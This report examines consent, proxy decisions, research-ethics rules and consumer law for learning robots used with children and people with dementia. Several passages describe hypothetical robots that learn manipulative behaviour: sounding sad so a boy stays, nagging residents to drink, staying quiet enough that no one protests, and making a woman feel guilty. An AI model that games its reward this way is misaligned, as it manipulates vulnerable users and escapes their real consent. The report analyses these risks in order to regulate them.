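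*What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports what 55 older people in focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain thought about relatives adjusting a robot. In one scenario, Frank's daughter might reprogramme his robot to interest him in an online fishing forum. Some participants thought she had no right to do this against his wishes. Many accepted some pressure as long as he could still say no, and one suggested pretending to have pressed the wrong button. Participants were less tolerant of changing someone's character. In another scenario, a robot would encourage a woman called Nina to be more polite. A French participant said that if Nina's daughter disliked her manners, the daughter could visit less often.

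The participants were thinking of users of sound mind, and several said so. Frank can try the forum, dislike it and tell his daughter to change the robot back. A man with advanced dementia may not know that anyone has changed his robot, so gentle pressure on him needs more justification than the same pressure on Frank.

### Parents and schools

A young child has never had the capacity to decide about a learning robot, so a parent has no earlier decisions to go on, and the usual standard is the child's best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against applying this standard as if all children had the same interests. A child may care deeply about painting or dancing, and a good proxy will try to see the choice from her point of view. But what she values does not settle the matter, because she may not see that something she wants would damage other things she cares about.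 If a girl loves teaching a robot French, that counts in favour of letting her, but her attachment to the robot is no reason to let its manufacturer use everything she says.

Parents can have the same three roles as the husband. A mother may agree to the robot, reward it for keeping her son at his homework and benefit from the quiet hour this gives her. She has more right to shape his behaviour than he will one day have to shape hers, because doing so is part of raising a child. However, he may object to what she allowed when he grows up, which is a reason to prefer learning that someone can later undo.

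Schools may also have an interest in a robot project, because it can bring them equipment, lesson material or good publicity. The school also chooses the class, sends out the forms and employs the teacher who corrects the robot, so a parent may find it awkward to refuse, and a child even more so. Whatever the law requires for parental consent, the child should still get the lesson if either of them refuses. In the French vocabulary study, some pupils practised the same words alone on a tablet, which could serve as the alternative.

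A pupil whose parents refuse could also play with the robot without teaching it. The school would set the learning rate α in that study's updating rule to 0 whenever she played, so that Q′ = Q and her taps changed nothing. She would still be using a robot that her classmates had taught, and her parents would need to know that.

### Supporting a decision instead of replacing it

Many disability-rights advocates object to proxy decisions altogether. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the convention called on states in its first general comment (2014) to replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making, in which a supporter helps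 the person understand the options and communicate a choice, but the person still decides. If nobody can find out what she wants after serious efforts, the committee wants others to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

A friend chosen by a woman with mild dementia could support her by explaining the robot again, showing her how it learns from a smile, and asking for her decision while the robot is out of the room. With this help, many people who would fail a single interview might manage the decision about local learning. Jaworska similarly expects proxies to help people act on the values they still have. Dresser also regards dementia as a disability, but she is more protective and wants families and professionals to reject options that would distress the patient.

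Critics reply that some people cannot decide even with support. Someone with advanced dementia may have no view about shared learning, and then the "best interpretation" of her will is really somebody else's decision, perhaps made with fewer checks than a court would place on a guardian. A person's wishes can also conflict, as when she wants both the popsicles and an end to the stomach ache. And the people who support her can steer her as easily as a guardian can. Some governments share these doubts. When Australia ratified the convention in 2008, it declared its understanding that the convention allows substituted decisions as a last resort, with safeguards.

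The committee's approach would still change what a proxy has to show. The librarian's daughter would have to connect the robot's learning to something her mother wants or has wanted, not just say that it would do her mother good. That seems a sensible requirement even where the law allows proxies to decide on the basis of best interests. If no such evidence supports shared learning, the proxy should refuse it.

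A person who needs a proxy now may not always need one. Block and Roberts (2025), in *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, studied 357,321 American nursing home residents whose preferences staff had recorded twice in 2019. For 40,799 of them, the type of respondent changed between the two records. In about a third of those cases, the resident took over from a relative or a member of staff, and 46.5% of the residents who took over from relatives had dementia. A daughter who agreed to a robot's learning while her mother was at her most confused should therefore ask her mother again when she is better.

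## What research ethics boards require, and what robot studies have done

When a robot is part of a research project, the family shares the decision with an ethics board, which approves the project and decides whose agreement the researchers need. Boards judge a written plan of what will happen to the participants. For a learning robot, the plan can describe how the robot behaves on the first day and how it learns, but not what it will have learned by the last day.

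### The American rules for children

Subpart D of the US regulations on human research (45 CFR 46) sets extra conditions for studies with children. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 1983 and applies it to all such research that it conducts or supports. An ethics board must place each study in one of four categories, depending on the risk and who might benefit. Under the general regulations, a risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations.

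| Risk and benefit | Further conditions | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | None | One parent, if the board finds that sufficient |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good for the child as the alternatives | One parent, if the board finds that sufficient |
| More than minimal risk and no direct benefit, but likely to yield knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the experience resembles what the child already meets or can expect, and the knowledge is vitally important | Both parents |
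| Other research that could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | The head of HHS approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both parents |

Two categories of research normally need both parents' agreement, but one parent's is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child. If a child in state care takes part in research in either category, the board must also appoint an independent advocate for the child.

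The researchers must ask for the child's assent as well. Under Subpart D, a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The board decides whether the children can assent, based on their age, maturity and psychological state. It can approve a study without assent if the children cannot reasonably be consulted, or if the study offers an important benefit to their health or well-being that they cannot get elsewhere.

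### A home robot and a seven-year-old

Suppose a university uses HHS money to place a talking robot with a seven-year-old boy for six months. The robot reads with him and uses his laughter and how long he stays to learn which remarks to make. The manufacturer also uses what the robot learns to improve other people's robots.

The study would have to fit one of these categories. Some harmless behavioural experiments with adults are exempt from the regulations, but HHS does not allow that exemption for research with children. Another exemption, for normal educational practices, covers research with children only in recognised educational settings. It might apply to a robot in a classroom, but is unlikely to apply to one in a boy's bedroom.

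On the first day, the robot is about as risky as a talking toy, so the board could reasonably call the risk minimal and accept one parent's permission. By the fifth month, the robot may have learned that the boy stays longer if it sounds sad when he gets up to leave. The board could argue that this is part of daily life because friends and younger sisters do it too, although they don't spend six months testing which tone of voice works best on him. The board has to guess how likely the robot is to learn something like this and how much harm it would do.

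A pilot study would be of limited help. If the robot developed this habit in 14% of homes, a pilot with 20 children would still miss it about one time in twenty. A four-week pilot would also provide little evidence of how the robot would behave in the fifth month.

If the board decides that the risk is more than minimal, it has to ask whether the boy stands to benefit directly. He might, if he reads poorly and the robot is likely to help. But the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for him as that of the alternatives, and one alternative is the same robot with its learning turned off. The researchers can't show that the learning version is no worse without the evidence the study is meant to produce, so the board would again have to guess.

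A study that poses more than minimal risk to a healthy boy and offers him no direct benefit is unlikely to fit any category in the table. He has no disorder or condition for the researchers to study, and few people would say that a talking robot addresses a serious problem affecting children's welfare. In practice, the board must reject the study unless it finds that the risk is minimal or that he will benefit. This gives researchers a strong reason to describe an uncertain risk as minimal. If the boy were autistic and the study concerned how autistic children learn social cues, the board could accept slightly more than minimal risk, with permission from both parents.

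The regulations tie risk and benefit to each "intervention or procedure", so the board can judge local and shared learning separately. Improving other people's robots does not benefit the boy. The board could therefore approve a robot that adapts to him but refuse to let the manufacturer have the results.

What a robot learns may also take a study outside the risk category in which the board approved it. Suppose only one parent signed because the board judged the risk minimal, and in the fourth month the robot learns to talk the child out of going outside to play. The board might have refused approval if it had foreseen this. The general regulations require researchers to get approval before they change a study, but these researchers have changed nothing, because the approved plan was for the robot to learn. A board could close this gap by listing in advance the kinds of learned behaviour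 it will treat as a change to the study.

A seven-year-old boy who simply starts playing with the robot has not given assent. He can probably agree to a robot that remembers what he tells it, but it is much less clear that he can agree to shared learning. Subpart D does not require researchers to ask him again as the robot changes, though a board could require it. In the British classroom study by Tarakli and colleagues, which these rules did not cover, parents consented and the children assented verbally. That seems enough for a 15-round quiz, but not for six months at home.

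### The missing rules for adults

The same regulations contain no subpart for adults with impaired capacity, so boards have to rely on general provisions. These call for "additional safeguards" for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, without specifying what the safeguards should be, and allow a legally authorised representative to consent for someone else. AAHRPP, which accredits organisations that protect research participants, notes that the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense have their own requirements.

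In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, made 21 recommendations on research with people whose mental disorders may affect their capacity. It suggested the government could put many of the recommendations into a new subpart. Like Subpart D, its plan sorted studies by risk and direct benefit, but it gave participants more say.

Anyone with the capacity to consent would decide alone. For studies above minimal risk, an independent professional would normally assess capacity. If the assessor found that someone lacked it, the researchers would have to tell that person before asking their representative for permission, and tell them again if the representative enrolled them. The researchers would have to heed any objection from the person, in all circumstances. *The Belmont Report* had allowed an exception for therapy unavailable elsewhere, but the commission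 dropped it. Researchers could later ask someone who had objected whether they had changed their mind, but could not pressure them.

The commission also wanted any board that regularly reviewed such studies to have at least two members who knew the disorders and the concerns of the people who have them. One of the two would be a patient, a relative or someone from an advocacy organisation. A person with dementia or a relative might well ask questions that an engineer would not, for example about what happens when a companion robot goes back to the university.

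Risky studies without a direct medical benefit would need more than the representative's permission. Either the person herself would need to have authorised that class of research while she still had capacity, or a national panel would have to approve the study or issue guidelines that covered it. The panel could not approve a study that reasonable, competent people would decline to join.

Advance authorisation of this kind would suit people with early Alzheimer's disease, who can often weigh a decision now but may not be able to later. A woman with the disease could, for example, authorise research with robots that learn her taste in music. However, the commission wanted more specific authorisation for riskier research. It is hard to be specific about a robot that may learn almost anything, but she could at least list what it must not learn.

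The subpart was never adopted. An HHS working group praised the commission's report and agreed that difficult issues remained. NIH, the main US agency for medical research, lists further reports from Maryland, New York, a federal advisory committee and a presidential commission, all issued before the latest revision of the general regulations took effect in 2018. In recommendations approved in 2008 and 2009 and published by HHS, the federal committee called the existing rules "all but silent" on people with impaired capacity and warned that a representative's consent is "not fully equivalent" to the participant's own.

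The committee nevertheless asked mainly for guidance rather than regulation, because guidance would be quicker to produce and easier to adapt. It noted that participants' capacity can rise or fall during a study, and wanted researchers to consider explaining the study again and renewing consent when this happens. A study of a learning robot would need to do the same when the robot changes.

The committee also complained that the regulations leave it to state law to define who may act as a representative, though few states had done so for research. The 2018 revision partly fixed this. Where no law applies, an institution may now accept anyone its own policy would allow to consent to the same procedure outside research. That works for a blood test, but a hospital is less likely to have a policy on who may consent to a robot learning from a patient.

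### England's rules and the Declaration of Helsinki

In England and Wales, sections 30 to 34 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 set specific rules for research involving adults who lack capacity to consent. They cover "intrusive" research, meaning research that would be unlawful without consent if the participant had capacity. Such research is unlawful unless an approved body has found that it meets the conditions in section 31. Separate regulations cover drug trials.

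The study must concern the condition that impairs the participant's capacity, or its treatment, and there must be good reason to think that it would be less effective with people who can consent. A university could therefore study how a robot should talk to people with dementia, but it could not use care home residents to train a general household robot just because they are always in. The study must also either offer the participant a benefit that outweighs its burden or aim at knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of her condition. If it offers only knowledge, the risk to her must be negligible, and the study must not significantly interfere with her freedom or with her privacy, as a robot that listens in her living room all day might.

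Under section 32, the researchers must consult someone who cares for her or takes an interest in her welfare, but is not paid to do so. If nobody is available, they nominate a person with no connection to the project. The consultee advises on what she would have wanted but does not consent on her behalf. If the consultee advises that she would have declined, the researchers must leave her out. Section 33 forbids them to do anything she appears to object to, except to protect her from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. They must also respect any earlier statement of her wishes that they know about, and withdraw her without delay if she indicates in any way that she wants to stop.

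Section 34 covers people who lose capacity partway through a study, but only if the study began before these rules came into force. In a newer study, researchers need approval under section 31 before they continue with someone who has lost capacity. Anyone planning to leave a learning robot for a year with a person who has early dementia should get that approval at the start.

Many boards and journals expect researchers to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, although it is not law. When a person cannot give consent, the 2024 revision requires it from a legally authorised representative, who should take the person's values and preferences into account. Researchers must also seek the person's assent if they can give it, and should respect their dissent. Researchers may include people who cannot consent only if the study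 is likely to benefit them personally or involves no more than minimal risk and burden.

The Declaration is stricter than the English Act in one respect, because it requires that a benefit be likely, while the Act accepts a possible benefit if the burden is proportionate to it. The two largely agree on when research may include people who cannot consent. The Declaration allows it only if the condition that prevents them from consenting is a necessary characteristic of the group being studied, so it too would stop the university from training a general household robot on residents who cannot consent. Under the revision, researchers should also weigh the harm of leaving vulnerable people out. For example, a robot that has learned only from healthy adults may work badly for people with dementia.

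### What five robot studies did

*Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* (Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) followed 42 nursing home residents in Denmark who had sessions with the wheeled robot LOVOT over 4 or 12 weeks. In *Distributed agency in HRI* (Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues, 2024), a German and Danish team drove a plant-watering robot shaped like a ship through the common rooms of a care home for three days. Two researchers controlled it remotely while 15 residents looked on or touched it.

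In Japan, Otaka, Osawa and colleagues (2024) showed three small robots to 29 nursing home residents and measured the residents' expressions with face-analysis software (*Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*). HAAL, a project in Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands, combined a talking robot with trackers, sensors and a smart mattress. Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues (2025) describe its protocol in *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*. Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues (2026) used a robot to remind residents of a Spanish nursing home to drink (*Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake*).

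| Study | Who agreed | How researchers handled refusal | Did the robot learn? | Did consent cover learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinesen and colleagues | Some residents; for most, a spouse, daughter or son | They excluded anyone who refused | It can change as it gets to know its user, but the study did not measure this | Not mentioned |
| Graf and colleagues | Legal guardians; staff informed the residents | A negative reaction counted as withdrawal, a neutral one as consent | No | Not applicable |
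| Otaka and colleagues | Residents with milder impairment; for the others, relatives, plus the resident's own approval | They showed each robot unless the resident refused | No learning described | Not applicable |
| Amabili and colleagues | The person with dementia; a representative as well if the person could not validly consent | The person's will overrode the family's, and anyone could withdraw | The robot did not, but the monitoring software did | Not mentioned |
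| Vallès-Carvajal and colleagues | The resident or a legal representative | A right to withdraw; they observed no refusals | No, it gave standard replies | Not applicable |

None of these studies describes consent to a robot's learning, so they offer little precedent for it. The closest case is a study of LOVOT, a robot whose personality can change as it becomes familiar with its user. Dinesen and colleagues asked the regional ethics committee for approval, and the committee replied by email that they did not need any because the robot was not a medical device and the project included no new treatment. The researchers followed the Declaration of Helsinki anyway. They also kept the robot offline, partly so that no data would reach the manufacturer's server in Japan, and this ruled out shared learning during the study.

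Neither of the committee's two reasons concerned how the robot might affect the residents. Most residents showed more positive expressions after a session, but some became overstimulated, and staff took one man away because he reacted violently. An ethics board would at least have asked who would watch for such reactions.

HAAL is the clearest example of learning that consent can easily miss. Its robot, Tessa, speaks messages that caregivers write and schedule, and does not learn from the user. But the software behind it learns each person's daily habits and alerts caregivers to anything unusual. The team also used data from testing one version of the platform to refine the next, which it intended to sell. This is a form of shared learning, because people with dementia in the first round helped improve a product for others. The published account of consent covers capacity and family influence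 thoughtfully but does not mention this use of their data.

### Who signed, and what counted as no

The studies differ most in how researchers decided who could sign their own consent form. Otaka and colleagues used the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale from 0 (no dementia) to 3 (severe). Residents rated 0 or 1 signed for themselves. For those rated 2 or 3, the researchers obtained a relative's consent, then explained the procedure to the resident in plain language and asked for their approval.

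A cut-off like this is quick and treats everyone alike, but it measures how severe a person's illness is rather than whether they can make this particular decision. The rule did little harm in this study because each stage lasted about 30 seconds and the residents also had to approve. For a learning robot, it would let some people consent who can't understand the decision and exclude some who can.

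Dinesen and colleagues set out to recruit people with mild dementia, yet relatives signed for most of them. Either many residents were more impaired than the criterion suggests, or relatives signed for people who could have decided for themselves. HAAL listed "capacity to consent" as a condition of entry but enrolled 14 people in the Netherlands at the two most severe stages of cognitive decline. The protocol also provides for representatives, so the team evidently expected some participants to lack capacity, which a board could not have learned from the entry criteria alone.

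HAAL's "double consent" is the best of these arrangements in principle. The representative has to agree, and the researchers also check throughout whether the person is willing, and put the person's will above the family's. Double consent does not settle what to do when the person has no view on a question. Many people with severe dementia, for example, may have no view about data.

Graf and colleagues relied on much weaker signs of agreement. Their ethics committee advised counting a positive or neutral reaction as consent, because explicit decisions can be stressful for people with dementia. That concern is reasonable, but under the American definition for children, a neutral reaction would not even count as assent. In two of the 27 situations the researchers recorded, they saw no reaction from anyone, which would count as agreement under the committee's rule. In three others, residents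 grabbed the robot aggressively, and some tried to tip it over. They may have been objecting, but they may also have been curious about the robot.

The answer matters little for a slow robot that waters plants in a common room, but the rule would be dangerous for a robot that learns from people's reactions. Such a robot could learn to avoid negative reactions, for example by staying just quiet enough that a resident never protests. Everything else it did would then count as something she had agreed to.

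Vallès-Carvajal and colleagues report that all 57 participants agreed to take part and that none refused to interact with the robot during the month. The home had room for only 60 residents, so almost everybody joined. The team did not record whether individual residents responded to the robot's reminders, so someone who ignored it six times a day would not have appeared as a refusal. The high participation may therefore not mean that the robot was popular. Residents on the robot's floors drank about 354 millilitres a day less than residents whom staff reminded, after adjustment for how much they drank before the study and how dependent they were. The researchers assigned whole floors rather than individual residents, so something other than the robot may have caused the difference.

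Staff already enter how much each resident drinks, and a version of this robot could learn from those records. If it were rewarded for every extra glass, it might learn that nagging gets residents to drink more. Residents who had agreed to friendly reminders would not have agreed to nagging, and they would not have known to expect it from a consent form that mentioned only "personalised encouragement".

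### How care professionals handle consent

Outside research, care staff make most of these judgements without a board. Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, interviewed 20 professionals who had used robots in nursing homes and geriatric hospitals in and around Paris. They saw consent as a one-time formal step and assent as something to check throughout a session by watching for signs such as grimacing or turning away.

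The professionals differed on what counted as a refusal. A geriatrician treated even "a slight disagreement" as one. An activity leader was more willing to continue if the person did not scream, cry or try to leave. Both work with people who may be unable to explain themselves, and one could stop a session that the other would continue with the same resident. Several also offered the robot again after a refusal, because some people who first found it insulting later came back to watch. They agreed that staff should not insist if someone refuses every time.

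One psychologist said that residents or their relatives consent to all of an institution's activities on admission, and that staff then look for the resident's assent to each one. This may be adequate for singing or gymnastics, but it is a poor basis for using a learning robot, because they sign before anyone has mentioned the robot, and a resident's assent to a session does not cover what the robot learns from it.

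Some of the professionals were also reluctant to explain too much, because although they did not want to mislead residents, they feared that constant reminders that the seal was a machine would spoil the benefit. Staff who prefer to avoid such reminders are unlikely to explain how the machine learns. Ware and colleagues recommend clear explanations, staff training and stopping at any sign of withdrawal. They did not interview older people or families, who might have set a different threshold.

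### Where the boards' authority ends

Sedenberg and colleagues explain that ethics boards in the United States regulate only medical research and federally funded research. A company that studies its customers with its own money usually needs no approval, and even a partnership with a university often does not trigger a review. Some companies run private ethics reviews, but they follow no common standard.

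The boundary also depends on what counts as research. The federal definition covers systematic work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, and a company can say that it is only improving its product. Sedenberg and colleagues mention the "multi-armed bandit", a method in which a program tries several versions of something on users and gradually favours whichever does best. A companion robot that tries different ways to keep a woman talking is running much the same experiment on her alone. This falls outside the definition because it produces no general knowledge, but a board may still have wanted to know how it affected her. Shared learning comes closer to research because the company finds out what works on people in general.

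In 2016, Sedenberg and colleagues proposed that manufacturers build the principles of research ethics into home robots from the start. Users would choose which kinds of research may use their data, be able to change their minds later, and hear what the research found. The robot could explain the choices aloud and check whether the user understood them. Relatives could see the data of someone with reduced autonomy, but that person's preferences would come first where possible. Children would gain control when they grew up.

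They also want manufacturers to plan for information a robot may pick up by accident. In one example, while a dying man sleeps, his children discuss clearing out his house, and one of them unknowingly switches on his robot by stroking it. The next day the robot brings the subject up with him. No consent form would have prevented this, but a rule against the robot repeating what other people say might have.

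Sedenberg and colleagues prefer that researchers obtain consent many months before a study, so that participants may forget about it and the request does not influence the results. This would work badly for people with dementia. A healthy adult who has forgotten will probably recognise the decision as her own when reminded, but a woman with Alzheimer's disease may not, and by then she may also have lost the capacity to reconsider it. If researchers cannot ask in advance, their proposal would let researchers ask afterwards and destroy the data of anyone who refuses. With a learning robot, researchers would also have to deal with what it had already learned from those data.

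The most obvious objection is cost. Sedenberg and colleagues concede that privacy controls add to development costs and that a company may wait a long time to recover the investment. They expect economic incentives will probably be a large barrier. But they argue that good controls could reduce a company's legal risks and please its customers, and that shared data platforms could move some of the expense to the researchers who use them. Companies also have a commercial reason to ask for proper consent at the start, because universities may be unable to use data collected without it.

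Researchers also object to paperwork. The US government asked for views on impaired capacity in 2007, and a federal advisory committee found, in a report published by HHS, that academics consistently felt over-regulated. The committee took this seriously and advised boards to reserve intensive capacity assessments for studies with more risk and less benefit, since the assessments also burden participants. The robot studies give the complaint some support, because every participant in HAAL, or a representative, could have signed a perfect consent form without learning that the data would help to build a product.

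Review delays are a more serious problem for manufacturers than for universities. If each review took a month, a company that updates its robots every two weeks would always have two updates waiting, and a robot that learns locally may change every day. No board could approve each change, but it could approve the signals the robot learns from, the behaviours it may choose between and the limits on its learning, then review them again only if the company wants to change one. A robot that adjusts its volume would then need very little review, while one that learns from people with dementia how to prolong a conversation would need much more.

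## What the law requires of robots sold to families and care homes

A family that buys a learning robot in a shop usually has no ethics board to protect it. The family has to rely on privacy law, consumer law and, in New York and California, new bans on some talking toys. Most of these laws cover information that leaves the home or what a machine says to a child, and few deal with a robot that changes its behaviour.

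### Parental consent in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, protects the personal information of children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces it through the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, which it amended in 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule requires a company to notify parents and get their "verifiable" consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. Consent is verifiable if the company has taken reasonable steps to check that the person agreeing is the parent. Parents can also review the types of information the company has collected, have the information deleted and stop any further use.

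If a reading robot sends recordings of a seven-year-old boy's voice to its manufacturer, the manufacturer needs a parent's consent, because his voice counts as personal information. A narrow exception covers recordings that the manufacturer uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes at once. It would not cover a recording that the robot also used to learn what makes him laugh.

If the robot learned entirely on its own chip and sent no data out, COPPA would probably not apply, because the company would have collected nothing. But the robot could still learn that a child stays longer when it sounds sad. Federated learning, in which the robot sends out model updates instead of raw data, is harder to classify. Whether COPPA applies may depend on whether the company can link those updates to a particular child.

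COPPA is also hard to apply to household robots. It covers services directed to children, and other services only if the company actually knows that it is collecting information from a child under 13. If a service is directed to children but they are not its main audience, the FTC lets it ask users' ages and apply the protections only to those under 13. With limited exceptions, the service must establish a user's age before collecting any information. A website can do this by asking each visitor for a date of birth, but it is harder for a robot in a living room, which may hear a grandmother, a boy and the boy's friend within a minute.

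### Who may train on a child's data

Under section 312.5(a)(2) of the FTC's amended children's privacy rule, parents must be able to agree to the collection and use of a child's information "without consenting to disclosure of his or her personal information to third parties", unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC says that disclosing children's data to train AI is not integral. Even if a parent has agreed to let a toy record their child, the toy company therefore needs separate consent to pass the recordings to an AI developer for training.

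The rule requires the separate consent only for disclosure to third parties, so a manufacturer does not need it to train its own model on children's conversations. The manufacturer must tell parents how it intends to use the data, but it can ask them to accept the toy and the training together. Yet shared learning within one company affects other children just as much as training by an outside company would.

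Many talking toys send what a child says to another company's language model. That company does not count as a third party if it uses the information only to support the toy's operation. If it also keeps the conversations to improve its own models, it becomes a third party, and the toy's manufacturer needs the separate consent. A parent cannot tell from the toy whether the company is keeping conversations for this purpose.

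Another provision prevents companies from making a child's participation depend on giving more information than the activity reasonably needs. This might stop a manufacturer from adding a camera only to gather training data. It helps less if the manufacturer trains on recordings the robot needed anyway, because the provision limits what companies collect, not how they use it. The limit on storage may be more useful, since it lets companies keep children's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for.

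The rules for schools remain unsettled. The FTC proposed rules on when a school could authorise data collection without asking parents, but did not adopt them, because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own privacy regulations. Under the FTC's existing guidance, a school can consent for parents if the company uses the data for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose. That could cover a robot that adapts its French lessons to a class, but probably not a manufacturer that also uses those lessons to improve robots it sells elsewhere.

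### Children's data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a higher default age than COPPA for children to consent on their own. When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, the child can give it alone from the age of 16, though member states may lower this to 13. Below the national limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has done so.

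A company does not always need consent under the GDPR. It can process data to perform a contract, or for a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. European data protection authorities accept that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training an AI model. Companies must give particular weight to children's interests, so a manufacturer would find it harder to justify training on a boy's bedtime conversations than on an adult's requests for the weather. If it could justify that training, it would not need his parents' consent.

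If the company relies on consent, the GDPR is stricter than COPPA about combining requests. Consent must be specific, and it is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree separately to different kinds of processing where that would be appropriate. A European parent should therefore be able to accept a robot that adapts to her son but refuse to let the manufacturer train a shared model on his data, a choice that American parents have no clear right to make.

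### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act regulates what the robot does to its user as well as the data it collects. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and since 2 August 2025 companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

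The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices include examples similar to learning robots. One is an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, for digital rewards. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A third is a care robot that exploits an older person's vulnerable situation and forces them into activities, seriously harming their mental health.

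The ban applies whether distorting a person's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. If a robot learned to make a woman feel guilty and seriously harmed her, the manufacturer could therefore have broken the law even if it did not design that behaviour. Her daughter's agreement would not be a defence, since the ban does not depend on consent.

The ban's main weakness is that it covers only significant harm. If a robot talks a woman out of sending it away, she loses an hour alone, which few authorities would call significant. If it did so every day until she stopped phoning her friends, the case would be stronger, and the Act allows for harm that accumulates. But someone would have to notice the pattern and show that the robot had caused it. The ban also applies only if the robot exploits a vulnerability, so selling a persuasive robot to a healthy woman of 85 does not breach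 it merely because of her age.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot in the EU may therefore learn from a pupil's taps on a tablet, but not from an estimate of how happy the pupil looks. Detecting a smile does not by itself count as inferring an emotion, but a manufacturer that relied on this distinction would have to explain why its robot learns from smiles if not as a sign of pleasure. The ban does not protect care home residents, because they are neither pupils nor employees.

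### The gap for adults with dementia

Suppose an American woman buys the same companion robot for her seven-year-old son and for her mother, who has dementia. The manufacturer must ask for her verifiable consent for her son and let her delete his data. No federal law makes the manufacturer find out whether her mother can consent or who may decide for her. The woman will probably accept the terms on her mother's behalf while setting up the app, whether or not she has legal authority to do so.

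Several laws provide some of the protection that COPPA does. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and when a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company that told people with dementia that its robot loved them might be found to have deceived them under this test. But the FTC would normally act after the sale, and the law does not require the company to get anyone's consent beforehand.

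Some state privacy laws require consent before a company processes sensitive information, such as a health condition. Connecticut's law also lets a guardian or conservator exercise a person's privacy rights. Most relatives who look after someone with dementia are not court-appointed guardians or conservators, and a robot's manufacturer may never learn of the user's diagnosis.

Federal health privacy law can cover a robot's records if the manufacturer handles them for a care home that is subject to that law. It generally does not cover records from a robot that a relative buys and brings in. Residents of federally certified nursing homes have the right to refuse treatment and experimental research. A home could say that a companion robot is neither, although most residents could presumably still leave an activity they disliked.

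Laws on AI companions come closest, because they apply to users of any age. In New York, a companion must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A woman who talks to her robot for ten minutes six times a day may therefore hear the notice only in the morning and may have forgotten it by the afternoon. The notice also won't correct her if she mistakes a robot seal for a live animal, because it only tells her that the robot is not human.

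California requires a company to notify users that its chatbot is not human only if the chatbot would mislead a "reasonable person" into thinking it was. A talking robot that looks like a machine would probably not mislead such a person, so the manufacturer may not have to notify a woman with dementia who believes it is human. The state's additional duties, such as reminding users every three hours to take a break, apply only to users the company knows are minors (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 867*, 2026).

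European law has a similar gap for adults who lack the capacity to consent. The GDPR specifies who consents for a young child but leaves consent for these adults to national law. The AI Act bans serious exploitation of them, but it does not make anyone responsible for consenting on their behalf to a robot's ordinary learning.

Lawmakers cannot simply copy COPPA for older people. A company can apply an age limit of 13 without assessing each child, but no similar limit would work for adults. Applying a similar duty would make more sense when a company markets a robot for dementia care, or when the buyer says during setup that the user has dementia. Even then, the company would have to ask whether the user can decide for herself.

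### New York and California ban chatbot toys

New York and California have decided that a parent's consent is not enough for some children's products, and have banned them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on 24 November 2026, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California had approved its own ban, Senate Bill 867, on 10 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text. It gives no starting date, so under the state's usual rule the ban begins on 1 January 2027.

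| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | From 22 February 2027, for five years | From 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 |
| What counts as a toy | A consumer product that the manufacturer designs or intends for play by children aged 12 or under | A physical product that a company designs, markets or manufactures for play by children under 16 |
| What the toy must contain | An AI companion that remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue | A chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship |
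| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving injury | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Required study | None | None |

As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) required four state officials to study matters such as emotional attachment, parental controls and whether companies used children's data to train AI, and to report within four years. The amended version that became law does not require anyone to study the risks, although a June press release, the Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), still said that a task force would do so during the ban.

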